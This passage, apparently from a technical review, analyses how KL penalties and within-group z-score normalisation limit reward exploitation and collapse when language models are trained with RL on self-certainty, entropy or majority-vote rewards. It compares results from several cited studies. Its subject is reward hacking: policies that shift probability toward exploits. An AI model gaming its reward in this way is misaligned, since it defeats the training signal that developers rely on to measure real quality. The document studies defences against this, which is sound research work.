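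Normalisation within groups makes the gain finite. In a group of eight, no response can have an advantage above 2.65, so moving 0.1% of the probability to the exploit gains at most 0.00265 instead of 2,000. A penalty on a divergence of 0.02 outweighs that gain once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.13. If the penalty is the ordinary KL divergence and the policy is stationary, normalising within groups of $G$ responses limits the probability of any response to $e^{2\sqrt{G-1}/\beta}$ times its reference value. For groups of eight and $\beta=1$, the limit is about 200 times the reference value.

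This is the best theoretical case for combining the two defences, but with $\beta=0.04$ the same limit is a factor of about $10^{57}$, which is too large to rule anything out in practice. The bound also limits probabilities rather than quality, so an exploit that becomes 200 times as common may still do serious harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's theorems assume a reward that does not depend on the other samples, while neither Vojnovic and Yun nor Mroueh considers heavy-tailed errors. None of them proves that z-scores with a KL penalty preserve true quality when errors have heavy tails.

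### KL penalties on intrinsic rewards

The studies of intrinsic rewards tested the penalty on real language models, mostly with a $\beta$ of 0.005 or 0.01. Vojnovic and Yun's minimum at $\beta=0.005$ is above 99.99% when there are two possible answers, rewards are normalised as z-scores and groups are large, so the theory gives little reason to expect such a small penalty to prevent collapse.

Zhao and colleagues varied $\beta$ while training Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty for mathematics.

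| $\beta$ | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.4% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| 0 | 59.8% | 8.1% | 35.9% |
| 0.0001 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 35.4% |
| 0.005 | 61.2% | 15.3% | 37.9% |
| 0.01 | 61.8% | 13.0% | 37.1% |

The penalty hardly affected performance in mathematics, the subject of the training. It had a much larger effect on programming, where only the two runs with stronger penalties improved on the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty protects abilities that the training problems don't exercise. However, the runs were short and even the one without a penalty did not collapse, so the table is weak evidence on whether the penalty prevents long-term decline.

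He and colleagues tested that with longer runs. Under majority voting, a $\beta$ of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more variable. It did not prevent collapse with the entropy and probability rewards. Training on self-certainty did not collapse, but it had also completed a full pass through the data without a penalty, so the penalty may not be the reason. He and colleagues suggest that KL regularisation suits fixed rewards and cannot stabilise a reward that changes with the policy. This can't be the whole explanation if Zhao and colleagues kept their default penalty in the run with a frozen scorer, because that run collapsed even though its reward was fixed.

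In the programming study, Jin and colleagues found that the same penalty slowed the growth of self-certainty but did not stop the decline. Accuracy peaked at 15.0% and fell to 13.0% by step 80, while responses shrank from more than 7,000 tokens at the start to about 1,460. The run without a penalty had 9.3% accuracy, but this was measured at step 200, so the benefit of the penalty may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

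With token-level entropy as the reward, the KL penalty changed how training failed. Responses shrank to about 1,040 tokens instead of growing to the maximum of about 8,100, and accuracy ended at 12.7% rather than 13.9%. With two other certainty rewards, the penalty raised final accuracy slightly, from 13.9% to 14.2% and from 13.3% to 14.1%. On a seven-billion-parameter model, it again kept responses longer and more varied but did not improve final accuracy much.

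The shrinking spread may explain part of this pattern. In any run that divides by the standard deviation, a fixed $\beta$ restrains the raw certainty score less as responses become more alike. None of the three studies tested this explanation by using the same penalty with both z-scores and mean-only advantages.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent training runs omit the KL penalty. One argument for omitting it is that a rule-based verifier does not need it. He and colleagues also found its benefit too small to justify the extra memory it requires.

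Three things can still limit drift. The learning rate and the number of updates bound how far the policy can move, ratio clipping restrains repeated updates on one batch, and the reward signal may disappear because all responses in a group receive the same reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, however, the signal disappears just as readily when every response is an exploit, so its loss stops the updates without limiting how common the exploit becomes.

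Developers can stop training early instead of using a KL penalty if they have a separate measure of quality to help them decide when to stop. Jin and colleagues recommend using certainty rewards only early in training and obtaining verifiable rewards where possible. Their runs with real test cases had no KL penalty and did not collapse at any group size they tried. With three passes over each batch and looser clipping, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was still 17.7% at step 103, close to its peak of 17.8%.
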